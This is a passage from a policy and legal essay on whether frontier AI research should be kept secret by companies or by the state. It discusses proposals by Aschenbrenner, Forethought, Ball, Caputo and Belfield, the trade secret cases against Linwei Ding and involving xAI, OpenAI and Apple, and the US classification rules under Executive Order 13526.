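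His better evidence is historical. Most of the physicists who stopped publishing on fission had rejected secrecy when their colleague Leo Szilard first urged it on them in 1939 and 1940. They changed their minds as experiments made a bomb look possible and the danger of a Nazi one more real. If researchers accept secrecy when they come to believe in a threat, what AI researchers say about classification today may not predict well what they would accept in a crisis. But the physicists faced a war, and several of the leading ones, including Szilard, were refugees from European fascism. It is hard to say how many AI researchers would see China as the physicists saw Nazi Germany, particularly those who grew up there.

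The Commission's proposal assumes instead that researchers will work under the contracts their companies sign. This does not hold for everyone, as Sofia Liguori stopped working the day after Google signed its Pentagon contract.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), by two brothers who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, draws on interviews with more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. Some of the researchers wanted more security than their employers did. At one lab, staff joked that they worked for "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies were probably taking everything. A former researcher said labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner, allegedly for leaking, after he wrote an internal memo criticising its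 security.

So at least some researchers think company secrecy is too lax, and would rather confide in officials than in their managers. We can't tell from Harris and Harris how common this is, because they had worked for years with insiders and whistleblowers who shared their worries. They also say that a large fraction of frontier researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals, whom they treat mainly as a security risk. A state project would also have trouble recruiting these researchers, because the government would generally not let them into a classified facility, even though many of them might be willing to follow the work there.

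### The case for several private projects

Whether companies or the state should decide what is secret is a separate question from how many projects there should be. The government could classify work at four competing companies, or the companies could merge and keep their secrets by contract. Much of the opposition to a state project is actually opposition to having only one project.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, is the most careful treatment. Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but its best guess is that it would probably be net bad because it would concentrate power. Rival projects have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's malpractice, and they have to sell their best systems to the public to stay in business. A single project would have no Western competitor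 and would be closer to the government. A small group could also build secret loyalties into its models more easily, since fewer outsiders could detect them. Lawmakers could give the project checks and balances, but these would be easier to remove than competition, and the project might ignore them once it had enormous power.

Aschenbrenner argues, roughly, that we don't control nuclear weapons by letting many companies own them. This is somewhat persuasive if superintelligence is mostly a weapon, but less so if people will also use AI to run businesses, do science and check what their governments are doing.

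The two sides disagree less about security than they seem to. Forethought accepts that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, because thieves would have fewer systems to attack and the project would have more money and government help. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign governments would try harder and perhaps sooner. If it were larger than all the separate projects combined, it might also have more staff and buildings to protect. And the government could provide or require strong security at several companies, which would remove much of the reason to merge them. Forethought admits that it is not expert in security. If several companies cannot be made secure, one of the main reasons for its best guess no longer holds.

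It also denies that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily just one, competition law discourages monopoly, and officials who want to be heavily involved can do so through contracts.

A researcher who objects to her employer's secrecy can move to another lab if several exist, but if there were only one project, she would have to leave frontier research to get away from it. Her staying would then be weaker evidence that she accepts the secrecy than it is now, even if the rules hadn't changed.

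Dean Ball, a policy analyst, bases his case against central government control more on incentives. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that government authorise several private bodies to certify AI companies' safety practices. Companies could choose whether to join, and those that met the standard would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing their models. The private bodies would compete, so none would have a monopoly on regulation. The government would supervise them to prevent a race to the bottom.

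Ball fears that a central regulator would give lawyers, doctors, teachers and other threatened professions a single place to lobby for slowing AI down. He also doubts that Congress would fund it properly, since the office that enforces export controls on AI chips has too little money and outdated computers despite bipartisan support. On secrecy, he argues that labs would benefit from telling each other about dangers, but worry about competition law if they talk directly and about aggressive regulators if they tell the government. A neutral private body could receive the information instead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has already begun to do this.

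Ball's private certification scheme is a reasonable answer to the problem of sharing safety findings, but it does not address Aschenbrenner's concern about espionage, since a private certifier has no counterintelligence service. Ball was writing about safety standards, and his scheme would not prevent the government from also guarding the labs.

Since 2024, these writers have changed their work more than their conclusions. By September 2024, according to a seminar biography, Aschenbrenner (2024) had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, which gave him a financial stake in private AI even as he forecast that the state would take it over. Forethought updated its note in March 2025 but kept its tentative verdict. In January 2026 it published *The International AGI Project Series*, which examines whether governments should develop AGI together, but described most of the series as unfinished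 work from a line of research it did not plan to continue.

### Classifying ideas only where they are dangerous

A government can classify some AI research without running it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, considers this option because progress may come to depend less on huge numbers of chips, which officials can count, and more on clever methods, which they might then want to control. He thinks they should classify research only in "extremely narrow and dangerous domains".

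One of his reasons is that officials would struggle to know which ideas to restrict, and that making researchers register every possible breakthrough would slow down a great deal of harmless work. He also sees a serious risk that governments would abuse the power. And he doubts that the restrictions would achieve much, because rivals reproduce advances from very little information. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, within a few months.

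The DeepSeek case counts against company secrecy just as much, since OpenAI kept o1's methods secret. But anyone could try o1, so DeepSeek had a large hint, because it knew that the approach worked and could see roughly what it achieved. A method that a lab used only internally might stay secret for longer. Caputo's narrow approach would at least limit how many outsiders a classification rule silenced. Natural candidates for classification would include an attack on a widely used cipher and instructions for making a pathogen, but not a better general method for training models.

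But general methods may be what a foreign rival most wants. Aschenbrenner's list of secrets to protect is mostly things Caputo would leave unclassified. Caputo suggests that governments might use intellectual property law for some of these, for instance by buying out patents on dangerous advances. Buyouts would pay inventors and let officials control use, but they would do little to keep an advance secret, because patenting an invention normally makes it public.

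### Designs that share control

Most practical proposals fall somewhere between a private lab and a state-run project like Los Alamos. The simplest is to make some of a lab's employees cleared contractors while their colleagues do other work. The NSA is considering a small version of this, a clearance requirement for cryptography. Clearing only some employees confines the intrusion to a few people, but it also divides the lab, because only they are allowed to know certain results.

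Under a second arrangement, the state helps to guard the company without deciding what its researchers may publish. It might advise on security, test the company's defences or warn it about particular spies. Companies have begun preparing for the strictest standards themselves. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a cross-industry task force of about 40 people that aims to give American labs the option of adopting the highest of five proposed security levels within three years. Even the best-equipped governments would struggle to steal from a lab that did so, and the lab would still legally own its secrets.

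Labs have reasons not to tighten security first. Aschenbrenner compares security to a commons. If one lab accepts a ten percent slowdown, it may lose to its competitors, but if all of them accept it, the country keeps its secrets and most of its speed. Speaking to Harris and Harris, a former OpenAI researcher guessed that executives ignore the danger because nobody will fire them for bad security, while falling behind would end their chance at glory. An American company also generally may not turn away non-citizens to reduce espionage risk unless the government requires it to. Strict security inside companies may therefore need a government order, even if no official ever sees the secrets.

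Belfield (2024) proposes the most ambitious of the mixed designs. Under *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together, whereas Caputo and Ball would leave research where it is. Belfield models the partnership on the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds in a programme that several allied governments help pay for. He thinks outright nationalisation is very unlikely, since buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would provoke long legal fights. In his partnership, the American government would make the main decisions, but companies and allies could object, and they "could always withdraw". He expects the threat of withdrawal to make the project more cautious than a secret national one.

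Belfield gives companies and countries the right to leave but does not say what would happen to their researchers. If the government had classified the partnership's methods, cleared employees would have to protect them for life. A company that withdrew would then have staff who could not use much of what they knew, which would make the right to leave less valuable than it sounds. Leaving would be an even weaker option for researchers under Aschenbrenner's plan, who would have less freedom to leave.

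People who cannot easily leave need another way to resist a bad decision. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests formal channels for dissent, stronger protection for whistleblowers and a procedure for technical staff to trigger an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model. Researchers at today's labs mostly lack such powers. A state project that really granted them might deserve its researchers' acceptance more than a company does, but nobody yet knows whether the board would be allowed to use its veto in a race with China.

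Barnett and Scher doubt that good design would make a national project safe. They think such a project would rush to build AI that nobody could control. They still want secrets guarded, partly because a worldwide halt to dangerous AI research would be harder to enforce if the methods had already spread. They list ways to persuade companies to merge their labs into a national project: payment, computing power, help with security, patriotism and legal compulsion. Only patriotism draws on much the same motive as Aschenbrenner's appeal to duty.

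### Would strict security drive researchers away?

Critics of state control often say that the best people would not put up with it. Belfield writes that under the strictest security, investigators might ask about a researcher's finances, drug use and sexual preferences, and she might need permission to attend a conference abroad. She would work without her phone, and perhaps without Slack, in a cramped, windowless room that he compares to a shipping container. He concludes that such rules "are likely to severely impact recruitment and retention" and would also slow research.

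He cites no data or studies to support this. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* similarly argues that security good enough to stop a state would slow research considerably, but people can work more slowly without resigning. The claim about recruitment is plausible mainly because the conditions sound unpleasant and these researchers have other offers.

Some evidence suggests otherwise. Ball, who had good reason to stress the government's weakness as an employer, notes that the British and American AI safety institutes had by most accounts hired able experts despite rigid pay scales and slow hiring, so he left recruitment off his list of problems peculiar to government. However, the institutes' staff had chosen public service, and nobody had classified work they were already doing. Trading firms also combine secrecy with very talented employees, but they don't ask employees about their sex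 lives, and they pay them a great deal.

The claim also covers people who would leave for different reasons. A Chinese citizen may have to leave because she cannot get a clearance. An American colleague may have no objection to classification but hate working in a windowless room, and she would hate it just as much if her employer had built it. Another may refuse on principle to work on secrets for the Pentagon, even at her old desk. Only this last colleague rejects state secrecy itself.

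The usual comparison is misleading because it sets company secrecy at the labs, which has so far been fairly light, against state security at its heaviest. Researchers who prefer company secrecy may only be preferring lighter rules. A fair test would compare a company that adopted the strictest security voluntarily with one that adopted the same measures on government orders.

The answer also affects Aschenbrenner's arithmetic. He weighs a ten percent slowdown against the loss of every secret, and on those figures strict security is obviously worth it. But he counts only the friction that security adds to the work, not the researchers it might drive away. If a few of the people behind the main breakthroughs left, the slowdown could be much larger, and if they joined a lab abroad, the security measures would have helped spread the secrets they were meant to protect.

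### Predictions that would separate the positions

Few of these authors state their views as forecasts about researchers, but their arguments imply some, and events could show them to be wrong.

If Aschenbrenner is right about duty, a clearance requirement should cause few resignations among people who can get a clearance, especially after a public scare about Chinese espionage. If Belfield is right, eligible people should also leave or turn down offers, mostly where the rules change their daily lives, and labs should have to pay more to fill cleared jobs. If researchers object to the state itself, they should leave even where working conditions stay the same, and other private labs with equally strict secrecy should find it easy to hire them. The NSA's proposed rule would allow a comparison between the cryptographers it covered and colleagues at the same company who had similar pay and shares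 but were not covered. Both groups would be small, though, and a researcher waiting for her shares to vest might stay for a year after deciding to leave.

State control could reduce some leaks and increase others. Aschenbrenner expects vetting and the threat of prison to reduce the flow of methods to foreign governments. Those who doubt that researchers would accept state control should expect more disclosures to journalists or members of Congress about how the government uses the technology. Researchers under company secrecy have also made disclosures out of conscience, telling outsiders about their labs' poor security. Counting known leaks would do little to settle which arrangement leaks less, because the count would miss successful spies and a project with better detection might seem to leak more.

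The sharpest disagreement is over how quickly rivals catch up. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that American labs could be years ahead if they kept their secrets. He argued that a lead of one or two years would leave time to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of a month or two would not. Caputo's argument implies that rivals would close most gaps within months, whether a company or the state kept the secret. DeepSeek's speed fits Caputo's view, but we can't tell from speed alone whether a rival stole a method, hired someone who knew it, inferred it from a product or found it independently. A more informative test would compare how quickly rivals match methods used in public products with how quickly they match methods used only internally. If rivals match both equally fast without hiring anyone from the original lab, even a very secure state project would gain little time. If the internal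 methods stay secret for years until somebody leaves, Aschenbrenner is right that they can be protected, and the dispute is again about whether the people who know them would stay.

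## Trade secret law and what the AI cases show

American trade secret law forbids a rival to steal a lab's method, but lets it infer the method from a product or discover it independently. The law is harder to apply when the rival hires a researcher who knows the method, because the rival may use her skill but not her old employer's secrets, and the two are hard to separate. Few courts had dealt with this problem at AI companies by the end of 2026. Their decisions so far suggest that the law is fairly effective at punishing employees who copy files, but much less effective at stopping a method from moving with the people who know it.

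The two main federal trade secret statutes are the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which made stealing trade secrets a federal crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which let the owners of trade secrets sue in federal court. Both leave state trade secret laws in place.

### What a company has to prove

WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes the text of both statutes. To win a civil case under the 2016 Act, a lab has to establish four things:

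1. It owns information that gets its value from being secret and that competitors could not readily find out by proper means. Almost any technical or business information can qualify, including a method nobody has written down.
2. It took reasonable measures to keep the information secret.
3. The secret relates to a product or service that the lab sells, or means to sell, across state or national borders.
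4. The defendant misappropriated the secret. Someone does this by acquiring it with reason to know that another person got it by improper means. Disclosing or using it without the owner's consent also counts, if the defendant had reason to know that it came from theft or from someone with a duty to keep it.

Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, spying, and persuading someone to break a promise of secrecy. They do not include independent discovery or reverse engineering (studying a product to learn how it works). The lab has to sue within three years of when it discovered the misappropriation or should have.

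If the labs guarded their methods as loosely as Aschenbrenner described in 2024, a defendant could argue that they hadn't taken the reasonable measures the law requires, and that some of those methods were no longer legally trade secrets. A lab that wants to be able to sue therefore has a reason to restrict access and monitor its staff, even if it isn't worried about spies.

If the lab wins, the court can order the defendant to stop using or disclosing the secret. It can also issue an order to prevent threatened misappropriation. The lab can recover its losses and the defendant's unjust gains, or a reasonable royalty. If the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can add up to twice that sum and make the defendant pay the lab's legal fees. In extraordinary circumstances, the court can have officers seize the property that holds the secret without warning the defendant, but it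 must then hold a hearing within seven days.

A court may not use an injunction under the Act to prevent someone from taking a job, and this limit probably matters more to AI researchers than the powers it restricts. The court may set conditions on the job, but only based on evidence of threatened misappropriation and "not merely on the information the person knows". A lab therefore can't use the Act to keep a researcher from joining a competitor just because she knows how the lab trained its best model, although a non-compete or the state-law doctrine of inevitable disclosure can sometimes prevent the move. The Act also protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law.

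### Theft and economic espionage

The criminal statute contains two offences, which differ mainly in what the thief has to intend.

Section 1832 covers commercial theft. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took, copied, passed on or received a trade secret, intending to give someone other than its owner an economic benefit. They must also prove that the defendant intended or knew that this would harm the owner. An individual faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000 on each count. An organisation can be fined up to $5 million or three times the value of the secret, whichever is greater.

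Section 1831, which covers economic espionage, instead requires that the defendant intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government, its agent, or an organisation that it substantially owns or controls. Prosecutors do not have to show that the defendant expected to injure the owner, and the statute does not require the benefit to be economic. The maximum penalty rises to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine for a person, and to a fine of $10 million or three times the secret's value for an organisation.

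Attempts and conspiracies carry the same maximum penalties as completed thefts under both sections. A court must also order a convicted defendant to compensate the victim (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Neither offence requires the thief to use the secret, so an engineer who copies a file with the necessary intent commits the crime even if she never opens it again.

### What Linwei Ding copied

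Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the data centres where the company trains its AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of trade secrets to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. Including other confidential material, he took about 14,000 pages. The trade secrets concerned the machines that train models, not model weights. They described Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics processors, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

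The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* summarises the indictment, which alleged that he copied text from Google's internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them. This got them past the software Google used to detect data leaving its network. Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu had offered him the post of chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

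Google nearly failed to catch Ding. According to The Wire China, a business magazine that reported on the trial, Google's security staff noticed in early December 2023 that he had uploaded 66 files, some with information about employees, and suspected he was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding was in China, but prosecutors alleged that a colleague had been scanning his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was there. He denied having another job and signed an affidavit that he had deleted Google's confidential documents from his own devices, and the investigator closed the case.

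Three weeks later Google received a tip about his activities in Beijing, where he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in November. This time its staff went through his laptop's logs and found hundreds of other files. Google told the FBI within days, and agents broke through his front door on 6 January 2024, about eight months after he finished uploading.

Prosecutors said Ding broke both his employment agreement and the code of conduct he signed on joining Google. In the affidavit, he also promised never to use or disclose the company's information. Neither these promises nor the monitoring software stopped him, and he was exposed only because somebody knew about a public event in Beijing.

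### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts each of trade secret theft and economic espionage, one for each category of secret. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them. His lawyers said he took notes to help him remember what he learned at work.

An FBI official called Ding's conviction the first for economic espionage involving AI. Less than seven months later, on 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. In June, Chhabria had refused to acquit Ding of theft or order a new trial. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes that order, in which he found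 overwhelming evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

The espionage counts failed because of timing. Prosecutors argued at trial that Ding stole the secrets by uploading them, which he had finished doing by spring 2023. Their evidence that he wanted to work with organisations controlled by the Chinese state dated from that autumn. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* describes a hearing at which Chhabria said he found it very hard to attribute the later intention to the earlier uploads. Ding also downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, and by then he was courting state-owned companies. But Chhabria told prosecutors that they had not presented this download to the jury as a theft.

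Judge Chhabria held in an earlier ruling, reported by Courthouse News, that a foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft. But the prosecution lacked proof of Ding's own state of mind. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge thought the evidence suggested only that Ding came to want "to make money off the Chinese government". Adams and Brown (2026) point out in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that even a defendant's ineptitude can undermine the proof. Ding had spent that April pitching to private investors, who turned him down.

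This makes section 1831 less useful against the danger that most worries advocates of state control. China could benefit from a stolen method whatever the thief intended, and an engineer who copies files to get rich from a start-up may not be thinking about any government.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding could have received up to ten years on each of the seven theft counts. He is appealing against his conviction.

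One prison sentence is not much to generalise from, and courts have been far harsher in other cases. In 2014 a federal court sentenced Walter Liew to fifteen years for economic espionage. He had sold an American company's method of making white pigment to Chinese state-owned firms. A related prosecution shows how long such cases can take. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley, reports that the Justice Department dropped its case against the Chinese Pangang Group for good in July 2026. In Sidley's view, the criminal courts are often the hardest and most expensive place to get a result, and it suggests lawsuits and economic measures as alternatives.

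In October 2026 the government used one such measure, imposing sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Officials can impose sanctions without persuading a jury, and sanctions can hurt companies that no American court could bring to trial, but they can't get a secret back either.

### Why xAI lost against OpenAI

Google and the prosecutors needed to prove only what Ding had done. A lab that wants to stop a competitor from using its secrets also has to prove something about the competitor, which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, failed to do.

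xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, accusing him of copying confidential files before he left for a job at OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI as well. It said that several former employees had taken confidential information to new jobs there, including source code related to its chatbot Grok. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI revise its complaint. On 15 June she dismissed it with prejudice, which means that xAI may not file the claims again. She thought it would be "futile" to continue, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026).

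Lin did not have to decide whether Li took anything. When a defendant asks for a dismissal, the judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. So xAI could have been entirely right about its engineer and still have lost. To make OpenAI liable, it needed facts suggesting that OpenAI had done at least one of the following:

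- *Induced the taking.* Someone at OpenAI would have had to encourage Li to break his duty to xAI. An engineer can copy files without any encouragement, for instance because he wants to start a company or to keep a record of his own work.
- *Obtained the secrets.* They would have had to reach OpenAI, and OpenAI would have had to know, or have reason to know, that they came to it improperly. Files that stay on an engineer's personal laptop never reach his new employer.
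- *Used or disclosed them.* Even if OpenAI hired Li and then improved its models, its own researchers might have made the improvement.

Li's alleged copying also took place while he worked for xAI, so it is hard to attribute it to OpenAI as the act of an employee. The closest thing to a link was a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin found that xAI had not shown that Li disclosed any trade secrets in it, or that OpenAI had induced him to misappropriate them.

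xAI's revised complaint added an allegation that OpenAI had encouraged a new employee to discuss his work at his previous employer, but the case still failed. *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lin thought the complaint rested on speculation. She found that it at most described OpenAI passively receiving information, which is not misappropriation under the 2016 Act.

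xAI may test that point on appeal, since it gave notice in July that it would challenge the dismissal. The Act does forbid a company to acquire a secret that it has reason to know somebody stole, and the difference between acquiring a secret and passively receiving it could be slight in practice. Still, some rule of this kind seems necessary. Without it, any new recruit could make his employer liable by turning up with a file that nobody had asked for.

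The rule leaves the company that lost the secret in a difficult position. It can search its own logs and show what a former employee copied. But any record of what happened afterwards is in the rival's messages and code, and the company may lose its case before it can demand to see them.

### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple's allegations come closer to filling the gap that defeated xAI's case, although they concern devices, not AI models. On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products, its hardware chief Tang Tan, and former iPhone engineer Chang Liu. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), Apple alleges that former employees used its information to help OpenAI develop hardware, got more information from Apple staff interviewing at OpenAI, and taught new recruits how to avoid scrutiny when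 leaving Apple.

Apple alleges that OpenAI's own managers asked for its secrets. If it can prove this, OpenAI did not receive them passively. OpenAI denies the allegation and says Apple is treating ordinary job interviews as theft and trying to deter employees from leaving for a competitor. Hundreds of Apple employees had already left for OpenAI.

Apple has also had more success getting evidence. On 13 October Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some records quickly and allowed Apple to question three individuals and company representatives under oath. Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports that he considered Apple's concerns about preserving some evidence "well-taken". The next day he said he was "highly likely" to forbid former Apple employees at OpenAI to use Apple's proprietary information. But he described Apple's request to inspect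 every device and repository containing its secrets as a "huge ask", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026).

OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, as Levytam (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*. The agreement is not an admission, and OpenAI may have given up little, since it says it doesn't need or want Apple's secrets. In late October Davila ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details about its recruitment practices and its employees' use of devices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). The two sides were still gathering evidence at that point, and the court had not found that anyone stole anything.

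Even if Apple won completely, its former engineers would still be in their new jobs. They would have to design a device without using some of what they know about device design, and the 14 forensic copies would not show whether they had avoided using it.

### Documents and knowledge

In August 2022 the chairman of Rongshu asked Ding to tell a staff meeting about Google's internal document library, and then asked whether any confidentiality requirements applied. Ding answered that the documents were subject to them "but knowledge is not" once a person has left the job.

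Ding's remark misstated the law, though it better describes what a company can usually prove. The federal definition of a trade secret includes intangible information, however a person stores it, and the criminal statute covers anyone who communicates a secret as well as anyone who downloads it. A researcher who memorises a training recipe and recites it to a competitor can be as liable as one who sends it by email.

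Copying files leaves evidence. Google could identify which documents Ding had uploaded, when, and from which laptop. Prosecutors could show the documents to a jury and call engineers to explain their value. But if a researcher remembers a method and passes it on, her old lab may not find out.

Suppose a researcher knows that her lab gets better models by introducing its training data in a particular order, and after three weeks at a rival she proposes trying something similar. To win a trade secret case, her old lab would have to hear about the proposal, define the secret precisely, and show that no published paper contained it. It would also have to prove that she was not just applying her general skill, which she is free to use under the British rule that Justice Stevens quoted in *Snepp*. The rival might then say that two of its own people had already suggested the idea. Each step is possible,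 but the lab could easily fail at any of them.

Other knowledge is even harder to trace. The same researcher may advise her new colleagues against an experiment because she watched it fail at her last job. Her advice saves them a month of computing time, but nobody writes anything down, and she might not realise that she is using a secret.

The law therefore protects model weights better than algorithmic insights. Someone who steals weights has to copy files and will probably leave traces, but a departing researcher can take many insights without copying anything. If she accepted the kind of offer from a Chinese lab that Aschenbrenner imagined, and brought no documents, her old employer might be certain that she had taken its methods and still have very little evidence to show a judge.

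This weakness may be one reason why researchers put up with company secrecy. Under trade secret law, a researcher can join a competitor and use her skills and anything she has learned that is not secret. A law that reliably stopped researchers from taking remembered methods to a new employer would have to restrict where they could work or monitor what they said there. Many researchers would probably find that much less acceptable, whether a company or a government did it.

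### What the law does after a loss

Trade secret cases usually begin after someone has taken the secret. Ding made his first upload in May 2022. Google discovered the scale of his copying in December 2023, a jury convicted him in January 2026, and Chhabria sentenced him that September, more than four years after the first upload. Any insight in those files about how to train models well would have been several model generations old by then.

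Courts can sometimes act sooner, by forbidding a threatened misappropriation or ordering a seizure. Both depend on the owner noticing in time. If Google's investigator had searched the laptop logs on 8 December instead of accepting an affidavit, the company might have acted before Ding downloaded the files to his own computer that month, although they had already been in his personal account for most of the year.

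If a competitor uses a stolen method to win customers, a court can estimate the profits and award them to the method's owner. But paying damages to the lab doesn't undo the harm if the method helps a foreign army, and the army won't obey an injunction. The criminal statute covers some conduct abroad, but an American court can imprison only people who are in American custody. During a trip to China in 2023, Ding told an employee that he wouldn't dare go back to the United States for some time, but he did go back, which allowed agents to arrest him.

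The threat of prosecution may still prevent some thefts without anyone hearing about it. An engineer with a house and family in California has a lot to lose from even a one-year sentence. The threat will have less effect on someone who is leaving the country for good.

### Discoveries that break no law

The 2016 Act permits reverse engineering and independent discovery, so a lab has no trade secret claim against a rival that learns its secrets only in those ways. If that is how DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1, OpenAI could at most have sued for breach of contract, and only if DeepSeek had broken OpenAI's terms of use.

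The law allows this freedom deliberately. An inventor who wants to exclude people who make the same discovery independently can apply for a patent, which lasts for a limited time and requires her to publish the invention. An owner who chooses secrecy gets protection that might last indefinitely, but only against people who obtain the secret improperly. This makes sense for commerce, where the public gains when a second company works out a better way to do something, but it doesn't help a government that wants to keep a dangerous technique out of everyone's hands.

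### Whether a company will sue

Only the owner of a trade secret can sue for damages, and it may have good reasons not to. A lawsuit costs money, and the loser may have to pay the other side's lawyers. In July 2026 OpenAI sought more than $1 million in legal expenses from xAI, arguing that xAI's lawsuit should never have been filed.

A company that sues also invites questions about its own conduct. Hours before the October hearing in Apple's case, OpenAI told the court that an employee who had left Apple for OpenAI and then returned had sent more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple said it had found no evidence to support this. OpenAI asked for time to investigate and for permission to bring its own claims. Frontier labs that hire from one another could easily face similar counterclaims, and each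 may prefer to tolerate some leaks to rivals so that they don't pursue it over the secrets it has gained from them.

A company may also sue mainly for reasons other than the loss of a secret. OpenAI says that Apple wants to frighten employees out of leaving. Whether or not this is true, an expensive lawsuit against one engineer could make others hesitate to take jobs they are entitled to take.

Even if the company does not sue, prosecutors can bring charges and the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction. But they would often need the owner to report the theft, explain the technology and testify that it was secret, as Google's staff did in Ding's case. A lab might reasonably decide that pursuing the theft of a method it has already replaced is not worth the trouble and embarrassment, even if a foreign government would still want the method.

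## Whether classification law reaches privately funded AI research

The government may want to keep a stolen method secret even if the company decides not to sue, and might try to classify it. But American classification rules mostly cover the government's own information, and a lab owns the methods it develops with its own money. Statutes on nuclear weapons and patents cover some private work. Otherwise, officials need a contract, the lab's cooperation or a new law, and courts might refuse to enforce the new law.

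### The ownership test

President Obama set out the rules in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Information can become classified only if it meets four conditions:

1. An official with the authority to classify makes the decision.
2. The US government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had someone else produce it.
3. It belongs to one of eight categories.
4. The official can identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably cause.

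Much frontier AI research would fit the categories of information that can be classified, which include cryptology, weaknesses in infrastructure, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. An official could also describe the damage from disclosure fairly easily, at least for an attack on a common cipher. The main obstacle to classifying privately funded research is ownership.

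The order's other limits are weaker. Officials may not classify basic scientific research unless it is clearly related to national security, and they may not use classification to restrain competition. If they significantly doubt that information needs to be classified, they may not classify it, but this rule gives nobody a right to go to court.

The order appears to have still been in force in December 2026. Mark and Scher (2025) treated it as current in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of possible restrictions on AI. In September 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* called the classification system's breakdown one of the least addressed failures of modern governance, which suggests that no president had just rewritten the rules.

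A president could remove the ownership test without asking Congress, but that alone would give him little power over the labs, because an executive order applies mainly to officials and people who have agreed to its terms. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency currently has authority to classify AI research in general. They expect courts to require a clear grant of that authority from Congress, as judges now do when an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance.

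### What the test means for different labs

If researchers at a lab that takes no government money find a faster attack on a cipher, an official who thinks it dangerous cannot classify it, because the government did not pay for it, produce it or receive it. If NSA mathematicians find the same attack, the agency can classify their version, but the lab's researchers remain free to publish theirs. In a similar case, British government code-breakers discovered public-key encryption, the basis of secure internet payments, in the early 1970s and kept it secret. American academics found it independently and published it a few years later.

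Work that a lab does under a defence contract can be classified because the lab produces it for the government. If an employee on the contract discovers something she thinks should be classified, she has to protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. A model that the lab trained with its own money does not become government information just because the Pentagon buys access to it. But if the lab then trains the model further on classified documents, the new weights might reveal what the documents said, and the government would presumably treat those weights as classified.

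It is harder to tell whether classification law covers general improvements. A researcher working on a Pentagon contract may notice a better way to train any model, and her lab may want to use it in its commercial products. Whether she produced the idea for the government depends largely on the wording of the contract. A cautious lab would keep its contract staff apart from everyone else, though this would somewhat hinder both groups' research.

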